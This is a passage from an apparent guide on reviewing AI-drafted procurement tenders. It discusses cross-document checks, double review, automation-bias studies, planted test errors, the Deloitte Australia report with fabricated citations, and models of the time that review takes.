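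A simple method is a table with one row for each deadline, amount, percentage and form of proof, and one column for each document. The table would show, for example, that the corrected desk requirement accepts equivalent labels but the online bid form has boxes only for "FSC" and "PEFC". A bidder with an equivalent label could then be unable to submit an offer that the specification allows.

Where a requirement appears in a document can also change its legal effect. In the coffee case, the Netherlands argued that the clause on socially responsible business was a condition for carrying out the contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead treated it as a minimum requirement for the bidder's abilities, partly because it appeared in the section of the specifications on turnover, insurance and experience. The law listed the abilities a buyer could assess, and socially responsible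 business was not one of them. A reviewer who checked only the wording of the clause would have missed the problem of which heading it was under.

If a comparison reveals an error after publication and correcting it requires significant changes, the authority has to extend the deadline in proportion to their importance. The coffee case shows that a late clarification may not be enough, so the comparison should be done before publication and again after the last edit.

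### Recording the decision

For each numbered item, the reviewer records the source passage, the version of the source, the decision, the reasons and the responsible person. For item 3 of the desk requirement, the record could read: "Rejected. The policy supports the restriction to FSC and PEFC, but Article 43 requires us to accept equivalent labels. Replaced with the new wording." The record should also list the omissions the reviewer found and give the buyer's reasons for leaving out any that were optional.

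The record shows the next reviewer which items to check again if the law or the text changes, and it can later serve as legal evidence. It is useful only if people fill it in. Nguyen and colleagues specified an expert sign-off for their materials but acknowledge that their records do not yet fully document it.

### Who does which step

Few people know procurement law, timber certification and the needs of schools equally well. A procurement officer can split the draft and trace most of the sources, then pass discrepancies and open questions to three people:

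| Person | Questions to settle | Access needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement lawyer | Which rules apply, whether they are in force, and whether the criteria and required proof are lawful | Current and earlier law, judgments, the full contract value and all tender documents | To stop publication until someone corrects a legal error |
| Technical specialist | Whether thresholds make sense, and whether bidders can prove compliance and officials can measure it | Full technical standards, product data and market information | To reject a requirement that is impossible to meet or measure |
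| Buyer | What the users need, how ambitious the criteria should be, and which optional items to include | Policies, budget, earlier tenders and user complaints | To make policy choices, but not to waive legal duties |

The buyer is the department that needs the desks and pays for them. It can require certified wood in all the desks or only in most of them, but it must accept equivalent labels even if the mayor prefers FSC.

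Bidders divide the work in a similar way. The company that Diener and colleagues studied splits tender preparation among sales, engineering, legal, finance and contract staff. Calendar conflicts made the work hard to coordinate, and employees saw tenders as a burdensome extra task. A public buyer should expect the same difficulties and put one person in charge of the final text. Otherwise, the lawyer may approve one version while the specialist corrects another.

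### When to use two independent reviewers

In a double review, two people with suitable knowledge check the same items without seeing each other's notes. Each should also list possible omissions separately, because a shared list would leave both with the same gaps. If a lawyer and a timber specialist each answer only their own questions, it isn't a double review, because each question still has only one reviewer.

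A second expert is most useful when an error could exclude bidders or change the winner, when many tenders will use the same text, or when the law leaves room for disagreement, as it does on whether labels are equivalent. Dates and fees that software can recalculate rarely need a second expert.

The food-safety study gives some support to double review. Hassani and colleagues assigned two reviewers to every specification, and in two of the three cases where at least one reviewer judged a specification implausible, the other did not. With a single reviewer, the verdict on those two would have depended on who reviewed them. A disagreement doesn't show which reviewer is right, so the office also needs someone with the authority to settle it.

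Two independent reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping:

estimated total = errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both

If reviewer A finds 6 errors, reviewer B finds 5, and 3 of these are the same, the draft contains an estimated 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 errors. Together they found 8 different errors, so about 2 probably remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all errors are equally easy to find. In practice, both are likely to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate is also imprecise with so few errors, but a small overlap between their lists is a good reason to check the draft again before publication.

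## How often reviewers miss errors

Expert reviewers overlook some errors and sometimes trust a draft more than they should. Researchers have apparently not measured how many errors procurement lawyers miss in AI-drafted tenders. In the closest controlled study, law students working with court files missed about a quarter of the defects on their own and about a sixth with AI assistance.

### Law students reviewing debt cases

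In a default judgment, a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant has not responded. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive as many as 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. They check whether the company claiming the debt has met the legal requirements, such as suing within four years of the last payment.

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested a program that helps with this review. For each requirement, the program finds the relevant pages and uses GPT-4.1 to copy the passages that bear on it. After confirming that the passages appear in the original file, the program recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation and links to the passages.

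After 80 minutes of training, the 66 participants each reviewed 12 real cases of about 55 pages, with up to 10 minutes per case. Everyone worked through the same seven requirements, but only one group saw the program's recommendations. The researchers planted no errors. Trained research assistants had established the right answers beforehand by reviewing every case three times and taking the majority view.

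The study compares 204 case reviews with AI and 204 without. Two of the seven requirements had no defects. For the other five, the published rates imply these counts:

| Requirement | Defects | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 32 | 29 (91%) | 31 (97%) |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 (68%) | 12 (63%) |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 18 | 11 (61%) | 17 (94%) |
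| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 (79%) | 12 (86%) |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) |
| Total | 89 | 67 (75%) | 75 (84%) |

Most of the gain comes from one requirement, for which the assisted students found six more defects. Worledge and colleagues describe that difference as only one or two cases, which doesn't match the percentages they report. For the debtor's address, the assisted students found one fewer defect. With so few defects, only the overall direction of the results is informative, and even that is uncertain.

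The paper emphasizes that the assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and needed 25.9% less time per requirement. But when errors are rare, accuracy is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch them. Each group made 1,428 decisions, and only 89 concerned a defect, so a student who approved everything would have been right 93.8% of the time. The assisted students were right about 93.7% of the time, and the unassisted students about 88.4%.

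The assisted students were more accurate mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. About half of their objections were correct, compared with about a third for students without AI. Of the roughly 75 mistakes that the assisted group avoided, only 8 were missed defects. Fewer false alarms save a court or procurement office time, but a missed defect leaves a judgment or tender unlawful.

The time limit may also have favoured the program. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded the remaining requirements as satisfied, which probably caused the slower, unassisted group to miss more defects.

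Court staff appear to miss far more errors than the students did. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, 10% awarded too much money, and 32% should have required corrected paperwork first. In a random sample of 92 requests, 6 had defects of the most serious kind, and the court rejected none of those 6. The unassisted students found 8 of 11 such defects.

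The conditions explain much of this difference. The court's attorneys have about four minutes per case, or little more than four seconds per page, to verify over a dozen requirements. The students had more time and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure doesn't include. Worledge and colleagues think the checklist itself may have improved the students' results. A procurement office could introduce a checklist without buying software.

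The experiment differs from tender review because people had prepared the files and the AI helped to check them, whereas a procurement reviewer often checks text that an AI wrote. The participants were also new to debt cases. However, both kinds of reviewer have to decide how far to trust a machine's conclusion.

### Automation bias

Researchers studied automation bias in aviation, medicine and the military long before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey distinguished complacency (relying on an automated system's advice) from bias (adopting the advice without checking it independently). They explained both by how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks will spend less effort on the one a machine seems to be handling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites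 a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they wouldn't have made themselves, and cross-checked less when automation was present.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For the school desks, a reviewer who accepts 70% certified wood because the draft gives that figure makes an error of commission. A reviewer who relies on the software for warnings, gets none, and so fails to notice that the draft excludes equivalent labels makes an error of omission. Staged review invites errors of omission because an expert given a list of flagged clauses will naturally look at those first and perhaps at nothing else.

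*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured errors of commission among pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers recorded whether each estimate was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, the experts moved to the AI's side of this threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38.

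The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560). This understates the risk from wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. A fairer denominator would be the number of times an expert had the right answer and the AI had the wrong one. The 7% also depends on how often this AI was wrong, so it can't be applied to a tender.

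The students in Los Angeles resisted the program's mistakes better and corrected most of them. In a few cases across the requirements, they accepted a wrong recommendation where unassisted students got the answer right. The gains from following correct advice outweighed these losses.

Expertise and motivation probably account for some of the variation between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three gave experts tasks from their own work, and found much weaker evidence of bias. The four that found no bias also gave experts familiar tasks.

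This is reassuring for procurement lawyers reviewing a familiar kind of tender, but less so for an official whose main incentive is to clear drafts quickly, because the crowd workers also had a reason to rush. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies still use artificial tasks and indirect measures. An office that wants to know its own detection rate will therefore have to measure it.

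### Do people and AI do better together?

In Los Angeles, students assisted by the program were slightly more accurate than the program alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the seventh, whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the program alone was right 93% of the time and the assisted students 91%.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes medical trials, which have produced mixed results. In one randomized trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. In another, doctors with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either of the last two trials.

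A public body can't assume that adding an expert to a good model makes the text more accurate. It helps when the expert and the model make different mistakes and the expert can tell which of them is right. A procurement lawyer can often settle a disagreement with the AI by reading the guideline or statute, while a doctor making a diagnosis may have no quick way to settle one. This is a reason to expect better results from tender review than from diagnosis, but nobody has yet tested it.

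### Anchoring, time pressure and rare errors

Anchoring means that a person's judgment stays close to the first figure or answer they see. A reviewer who reads "70% certified wood" is likely to ask whether 70% is reasonable, which it is, while one who starts with the guideline finds that it requires 90% for school furniture. A finished draft can also anchor a reader's view of the whole document. The Polish procurement jury, for instance, at first found the AI-written judgments legally valid. *Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people who worked with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

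In the pathology experiment, experts adopted wrong advice about 7% of the time whether or not they had to hurry, but their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. If the same happens with tenders, a hurried reviewer might miss as many wrong thresholds as an unhurried one, but the thresholds they missed would be further from the correct values. An office that counts only missed errors could therefore underestimate the harm from tight deadlines.

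Reviewers are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare. Psychologists first described this effect in visual searches, where people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 30 drafts comes to expect nothing wrong in the next one and stops searching sooner. Experience doesn't correct this habit. If 4% of drafts contain a serious error, a reviewer who approves every draft is right 96% of the time and may never hear about the errors they missed.

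Better models could make reviewers less attentive, so that they miss a larger share of errors. Suppose one draft in five contains a serious error and reviewers find 80% of these errors, leaving 4% of drafts with an error. If a new model reduces the error rate to one draft in 20 but reviewers now find only half of the errors, 2.5% of drafts still contain one. The published text has improved, but by much less than the fourfold improvement in the model.

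The Los Angeles court fits this pattern because serious defects were rare and staff caught none of those in the sample. But the attorneys also had very little time and no checklist, so the study doesn't show how much the rarity of defects contributed to the misses.

### Showing the reviewer the evidence

The best-supported remedy that researchers have tried is putting the source next to the claim. By contrast, Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, presumably because a plausible reason is persuasive whether or not it is true. Their program therefore quotes the court file, and a click opens the page with the passage highlighted.

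*Trusting the Tool* cites research finding that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. The Los Angeles results are consistent with this. Students saved 30% to 34% of their time on four requirements that meant searching many pages for a date, an amount, an address or a signed statement. They saved 18% on the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning, but that difference was not statistically significant.

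Worledge and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) with 206 law students. When AI highlighted the important passages in a legal complaint, students took 30% less time to complete the task, without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. For a tender, this suggests giving the reviewer the marked passage of the timber guideline instead of a summary of it.

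Preparation takes the most work. In Los Angeles, legal academics, judges and court attorneys had to agree on what each requirement meant before the developers wrote separate instructions for every step. Links also do little to help reviewers find omissions.

### Forming a view first

A reviewer can also decide what the answer should be before seeing the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* calls this "cognitive forcing" and lists it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Doing this for a whole tender would mean writing a second draft, which would cancel the benefit of using AI, but an office can limit it to the decisive points, such as the thresholds and forms of proof for the desks.

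It is uncertain how much it helps reviewers to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The pathology experts all made their own estimates first and still gave up 38 correct judgments. They might have given up more without this step, but the experiment didn't test this. In the 2026 medical trial, doctors diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, so the order was not decisive there.

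*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring reviewers to give a written reason for agreeing with the AI as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. A reviewer who has to justify only objections can save work by not objecting, and the first measure removes that incentive. The work also recommends that nobody's career should suffer for overriding the AI, which could happen where managers judge staff by the number of files they complete. These proposals are sensible, but the work reports no measured gains from them.

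### Planted test errors

In this method, someone deliberately puts errors into a draft and counts how many the reviewer finds. It measures the detection rate directly, and it may keep reviewers alert because errors are no longer so rare. If the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, the office can also estimate how many real errors exist:

detection rate = planted errors found / planted errors

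estimated real errors = real errors found / detection rate

Suppose that over a year an office plants 20 errors in its drafts, and its reviewer finds 15 of them along with 6 real errors. The detection rate is 75%, so the drafts probably contained 6 / 0.75 = 8 real errors, of which 2 remain. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so between 1 and 6 real errors could remain.

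Planting errors can also expose an ineffective checker before anyone relies on it. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) used a language model to check information that a person had extracted from ten research documents. The model found only 2 of the 61 errors that the researchers planted, about 3%: 1 of 10 wrong publication dates and 1 of 4 passages of unrelated text. It missed all 7 wrong descriptions of a study's aim and all 40 entries that the researchers had moved to the wrong row or column.

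The model often cited a page number for entries it had wrongly confirmed. A page reference therefore doesn't show that the model checked the entry, and a reviewer has to open the page. GPT-5's results on legal briefs suggest that newer models are much better at checking, but an office could still run this kind of test in an afternoon.

There is less evidence on human reviewers. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses how to test human oversight under the EU's AI Act, under which overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias. One option is a checklist with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about the bias. Another is to observe whether overseers detect faulty output. This is a far better test, because a person can know about automation bias and still miss an error, but the paper reports no results.

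*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had already encountered fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. This may be because bad experiences make people more careful, or because people who check more find more fabrications. If bad experiences do make people more careful, planting errors in drafts would give reviewers that experience before a real mistake reaches a bidder.

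Planting errors takes an expert's time, and an office might forget to remove one. The office should therefore plant them in a copy, keep a list of them and never publish from that copy.

### Highlighted uncertainty and second reviewers

Software can highlight the passages about which a language model is least certain. This helps reviewers find errors only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that leading models were confident and accurate on established Indian contract law but did badly on recent changes to a statute, where their rate of high-confidence errors reached 31.7%. If a model drafting a tender cited a superseded rule with the same confidence, the software would highlight other passages instead. Recent legal changes deserve a full check regardless of how confident the model appears.

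The program in Los Angeles flags a requirement when it can't find adequate evidence in the file. This is a safer signal than a confidence score because a reviewer can check the file to confirm that the evidence is missing or inadequate.

Adding a second human reviewer is the most familiar remedy and one of the most time-consuming. For the five requirements on which research assistants in the Los Angeles study found defects, independent annotators agreed on 88% to 97% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.50 and 0.77. Worledge and colleagues considered this agreement too low for reliable reference answers and added a third reading. Each reading took 14.1 minutes on average, so three readings took about 42 minutes per case, roughly ten times as long as the court's attorneys have.

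The researchers don't report how many extra defects the second and third readings found. Like two model graders, two lawyers who read the same persuasive draft probably share some blind spots, and the second may also read less carefully after seeing the first one's signature.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Several governments and agencies have published documents with invented sources, even where someone had reviewed the text. In the best-documented case, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates welfare penalties for jobseekers. The final report of 4 July 2025 cited books and articles that don't exist and quoted a court as writing words it never wrote.

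In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said staff had given AI tools a list of sources and draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in the required style. Staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case. Deloitte said they reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In its October 2025 apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that it had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The firm's training required staff to compare every output with its source. Both accounts can be true if staff reviewed the text but did not make all of those comparisons.

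The government also looked at the report before accepting it. Emails that DEWR released show that on 1 July an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Three of the links led to a "page not found" message. None of the 12 problems was about whether a source existed. The official called these "initial" formatting issues, so other staff may have checked more, but the department had given itself less than two days to comment.

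An outsider, a welfare academic, found the errors and alerted a journalist at the Australian Financial Review, who contacted the department on 22 August. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names Christopher Rudge as the person who identified the errors as AI hallucinations.

Simple lookups would have caught most of the errors:

- The report cited a book on welfare and administrative justice six times. A library catalogue or the publisher's website would have shown that it doesn't exist.
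- A law journal article from 2012 was also invented. The table of contents for that issue would have exposed it.
- The report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Opening the order would have been enough.
- In three places, the number given for that court case belongs to an unrelated migration case. A check that the number exists would have passed it, but comparing the number with the name of the case would have revealed the error.

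To support a recommendation, the report cited an article by Terry Carney, a scholar of welfare law, under the wrong title. According to the journalist's enquiry, the real article argues against the kind of system that the report used it to justify. Deloitte replied that this conflict was "largely academic" and that the criticism was misguided. Software could have found the wrong title, but judging the dispute requires an expert to read both texts.

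Errors survived several further reviews. On 22 August, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and the reference list. Five days later, the department passed on the journalist's discovery of the invented quotation in the body of the report. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed an independent review, and the department published a corrected version on 3 October. The web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists further corrections on 3 February 2026.

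The department also checked the footnotes itself, and its list gives a small sample of how often staff caught errors. The report cites a 2017 Ombudsman report as "No 3" in five footnotes, although it was No 2. Staff flagged the mistake in footnotes 52, 79 and 100 but marked the citation as accurate in footnotes 85 and 132. They also accepted two references to the "Zealand Productivity Commission", which omit the word "New".

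Staff found three of the five errors, but five is too small a sample to estimate a general rate, and different people may have checked different rows. The two misses are still striking because the list includes corrections that Deloitte supplied on 22 August, so staff already knew the report contained false citations when they completed it. They had also written down this particular mistake. A program would at least have treated the five identical citations the same way.

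Reports of the refund differ because some give the whole fee. In a letter of 8 September 2025, DEWR asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of 97,587.11 Australian dollars, including sales tax. According to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Finance Department told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had refunded $97,587. CFO Dive gives the equivalent as 63,000 US dollars. The 290,000 US dollars in some reports is the value of the entire contract, about 440,000 Australian dollars, so Deloitte returned about 22% of its fee.

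### Cases in Canada, Europe and South Africa

Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada. In November 2025, The Independent, a news outlet in Newfoundland and Labrador, reported that a health workforce plan Deloitte had written for the provincial government cited research papers that don't exist. A search for the titles would have revealed this.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports with false references in October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, became suspicious because many passages seemed inconclusive. They clicked on the source links and found that many didn't work (heise, *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*). In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. ENISA has since issued version 1.2 of its October report (ENISA, 2025).

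A program can test 492 links in minutes, and a reviewer can then look into the broken ones. Websites change, so a broken link doesn't prove that a source is invented. Spot checks are much less effective, since a reviewer who opened 20 of the 492 footnotes at random would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only correct ones.

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found that at least 6 of its 67 academic references were fictitious, according to *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University. Searching for each title would again have been enough to catch the errors. It is unclear what review the South African draft or the ENISA reports went through before publication.

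About 5% of the footnotes in ENISA's report and at least 9% of the academic references in South Africa's policy were wrong. These rates cannot be generalized to other official documents, because these two became known for their false references. Nobody has counted how many AI-assisted documents governments published in the same period without such errors, or with errors that no outsider noticed. Invented sources are also unusually easy to expose, since anyone can search for a title. By contrast, a wrong threshold in a tender for school desks would probably attract attention only if a bidder lost money because of it.

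## How review work grows with AI output

A language model can draft a tender much faster than an expert can check one, so the time it saves depends largely on how long the review takes.

### When AI drafting saves time

An expert who works with a language model writes the prompt, checks each item in the draft, corrects the errors and searches for omissions. A simple model compares this with writing the same text by hand:

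time with AI = prompting + (items × checking time) + (errors found × correction time) + search for omissions

time by hand = items × writing time

Prompting includes the wait for the draft, and writing time includes the checks an author makes along the way.

Suppose a city needs a catalogue of 100 criteria for school furniture. In this invented example, an expert takes 15 minutes to write a criterion, 6 minutes to check one against its source and 20 minutes to correct an error. Prompting takes an hour, searching for omissions takes four hours, and the expert finds 4 errors. With AI, the work takes 60 + 600 + 80 + 240 = 980 minutes, or a little over 16 hours. By hand it takes 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours, so the AI draft saves about a third of the time.

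AI drafting saves time only if the draft is long enough to make up for the fixed work:

minimum number of items = (prompting + search for omissions) / (writing time − checking time − correction time per item)

In the example, correction takes 80 / 100 = 0.8 minutes per item, so the minimum is 300 / (15 − 6 − 0.8), or about 37 criteria. Searching for omissions counts as fixed work because the time it takes depends mainly on the length of the sources. A short draft based on long guidelines can therefore take more time with AI than without it.

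The result is sensitive to checking time. If a check takes 12 minutes instead of 6, the total with AI rises to 1,580 minutes and the expert would have been faster writing by hand. Heavy editing also reduces the saving. If half the criteria need 10 minutes of rewriting, for example because the model paraphrased where the buyer needed exact wording, the total is 1,400 minutes and the saving shrinks to 7%.

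Even a model that made no errors would leave 900 minutes of work in this example, so the city could never be more than 1.7 times as fast. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) states this limit in general form and compares it to Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the speed of a whole job is limited by the part that can't be sped up.

The limit explains why estimates of AI's speed differ so much. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. When OpenAI announced the results, it claimed that models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. However, Lijo points out that the paper puts the gain with GPT-5 at 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails. Newer models should need fewer repairs, but if review takes just as long, the gain would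 stay below 3.6 times.

### Measured times in legal and regulatory work

Few studies time the whole process from prompt to approved text. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) does so for expert reports for German courts and insurers on damaged medical devices. A sworn expert witness prepared three reports with an AI system and three without. With the system, writing took 50% less time and research 33% less, but the final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%.

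These percentages are consistent only if the final review originally took no more than about 13% of the expert's time. If review takes 30% of the time and writing the rest, halving the writing time and doubling the review time saves only 5%. An office should therefore measure how much of its time already goes to review before it applies the 30% figure. The experiment involved only one expert and six reports, and the researchers did not assess how many errors remained after the review.

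The larger reported time savings usually cover only the first draft. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to summarize animal and laboratory studies for two applications to test new drugs in people. The system produced the first drafts in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, from 18,870 and 11,425 pages of source material. Experienced writers estimated that each draft would have taken about 100 hours by hand. The researchers call this a 97% reduction, but they did not time the review or the corrections.

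The drafts would have needed considerable correction. They were three to five times as long as those of experts, and 35% of the summaries lacked essential details of the study design. The paper reports no critical regulatory errors, but it lists omitting a mandatory dose-formulation analysis as an example of such an error and reports that the drafts omitted it every time. Takeda, the drug company whose applications the study used, and Weave, which sells the software, funded the study. The drafts could still save a lot of time, since the writers could spend more than 90 hours on corrections before losing the advantage, but nobody knows how long the corrections would take.

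*LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that legal experts need 3 to 4 minutes to review an AI answer to a legal question. The paper estimates that skipping the answers a model grader rated highly would cut the review time for one set from 8.25 to 5.45 hours. Experts later gave the skipped answers an average correctness score of 0.96, so skipping them would let some faults through.

Experience and legal training also affect review speed. In *Better Bill GPT* (2025), experienced lawyers took 195 seconds to review a legal invoice, early-career lawyers took 258 seconds, and experienced reviewers without a law degree took 317 seconds. If an office passes checks to less qualified staff to relieve its lawyers, each check will probably take longer.

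Checking an invoice or a short answer is simpler than checking a tender, and none of these studies timed tender drafting.

### Comparisons between clauses

Checking each clause against its source takes twice as long for a draft of twice the length. Checking whether the clauses contradict each other can take four times as long, because every new clause may conflict with all the existing ones:

number of pairs = clauses × (clauses − 1) / 2

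A draft with 100 clauses has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs of clauses, and one with 200 clauses has 19,900. At ten seconds per pair, comparing every pair would take about 14 hours for the shorter draft and 55 for the longer one. The number of pairs also grows quickly when a reviewer compares two documents, as with the 3,000 pairs in the Swiss furniture catalogues.

Reviewers don't need to compare every pair of clauses, because most clauses have nothing to do with each other. Greek legislation gives an idea of how few are connected. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) traced the citations in 1,660 official documents and found 24,360 links in a network of 3,964 laws. That is about 0.4% of the roughly 6.6 million links that would be possible if each document could cite any other law in the network. Each document still has around 15 links on average, which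 is a lot of reading for someone who has to follow them all.

Two clauses can contradict each other without either citing the other, so checking citations does not reveal every conflict. If a reviewer sorts 100 clauses by subject into ten groups of ten and compares only within the groups, the number of pairs falls from 4,950 to 450. The reviewer can then find conflicts between groups by listing all deadlines, amounts and forms of proof in a table. Software can also compare all 4,950 pairs and flag the suspicious ones, but the reviewer then has to deal with its false alarms.

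### Errors left after review

Suppose each of the city's 100 furniture criteria has a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others. The draft then contains 5 errors on average. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors, close to the rate for the law students in Los Angeles, finds an average of 4 and misses 1.

The number of residual errors varies from catalogue to catalogue around the average of one. After the review, each criterion has a 5% × 20% = 1% chance of still being wrong. The chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the city would publish at least one error in about 63% of such catalogues.

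Suppose an automated check flags 60% of the errors, or 3 of the 5, and the reviewer looks only at flagged criteria. The reviewer finds 80% of those 3, which leaves 2.6 errors. The same check can improve the result if the reviewer reads everything and uses the flags as extra warnings. If the reviewer recognizes every flagged error and finds 80% of the others, 0.4 errors remain.

| Method | Average errors left | Chance of no errors |
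|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.0 | 0.6% |
| Expert reads only flagged criteria | 2.6 | 7% |
| Expert reads all criteria | 1.0 | 37% |
| Expert reads all criteria and recognizes every flagged error | 0.4 | 67% |

If the check flags 20 criteria, including false alarms, an expert who reads only those skips 80 checks of 6 minutes each and saves 8 hours. But the city also publishes 1.6 more errors on average, so it saves 5 hours for each additional error. Lijo calls this the "break-even defect cost". The shortcut is worthwhile only if a published error takes less than 5 hours to deal with. A misprint in a product description may well take less, but a wrong condition that forces the city to cancel the tender will take much more.

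In practice, errors are often not independent. Suppose that in one of four catalogues, the model misreads a guideline and writes 20 wrong criteria from it, while the other three are correct. The average is still 5 errors per catalogue, but a reviewer who knows the guideline will probably notice the pattern and correct all 20, while one who shares the misreading will miss them all. The calculation also doesn't count omissions.

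More drafts mean more published errors, even if reviewers stay as careful. Ten catalogues of this kind would contain 10 residual errors in total on average, and the chance that all ten are error-free is about 1 in 23,000. If a better model halves the error rate but the office triples its output, published errors rise by half. Liu and colleagues expect a similar effect in the courts, where cheaper drafting is likely to lead to more filings and therefore more checking, even if models invent fewer citations. They compare this to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total consumption.

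### What changes when models improve

A better model may shorten review without improving the published text. Lijo derives this from search theory, under the assumptions that the reviewer knows the model's error rate and that longer checking steadily reduces the chance of missing an error. The reviewer stops when another minute of checking would cost more than it is expected to save. Below a certain error rate, checking is not worthwhile at all:

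threshold = average time to find an error / (cost of a published error − correction time)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to correct and 600 minutes to deal with after publication, the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10) = 0.85%. As long as the model's error rate is above this threshold, the reviewer responds to a better model by checking less, and 0.85% of the drafts still go out with an error. Published drafts improve only if the model's error rate falls below 0.85%, the office makes errors easier to find, or the consequences of missing one become more serious. This is another reason to show reviewers the source beside each claim, which makes errors easier to find.

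Reviewers seldom know the true error rate, and they can miss more errors if they underestimate it. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked business briefs against company filings. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the AI reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. It missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used one model with costs written into its prompt, so it doesn't show that people would react as strongly.

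### When sampling is defensible

An office with a large batch of similar items can check a random sample to estimate how many contain errors. If 5% of the items are wrong, the chance that 59 random items are all correct is 0.95 to the power of 59, or just under 5%. Finding no errors in 59 items therefore supports an error rate below about 5%, at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 items without an error. As a rule of thumb, the number of error-free items needed is about 3 divided by the error rate.

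These numbers are right only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only 80% of errors, the office needs to sample 74 items instead of 59, and 373 instead of 299.

Sampling saves little work on a single catalogue. To be 95% confident that 100 criteria contain fewer than 5 errors, a reviewer who never misses an error has to check 45 of them and find nothing wrong. If only one of the 100 criteria is wrong, the reviewer has to read 95 to have a 95% chance of finding it, so it makes more sense to read them all.

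A sample also corrects only the errors in it. A batch of 1,000 items with an error rate of 1% contains about 10 errors, and most will stay in the text. Sampling is therefore defensible when three conditions hold:

- The items are numerous and similar, and the office draws the sample at random.
- An error affects only the item it is in and does little harm.
- The office can correct it later without treating anyone unfairly.

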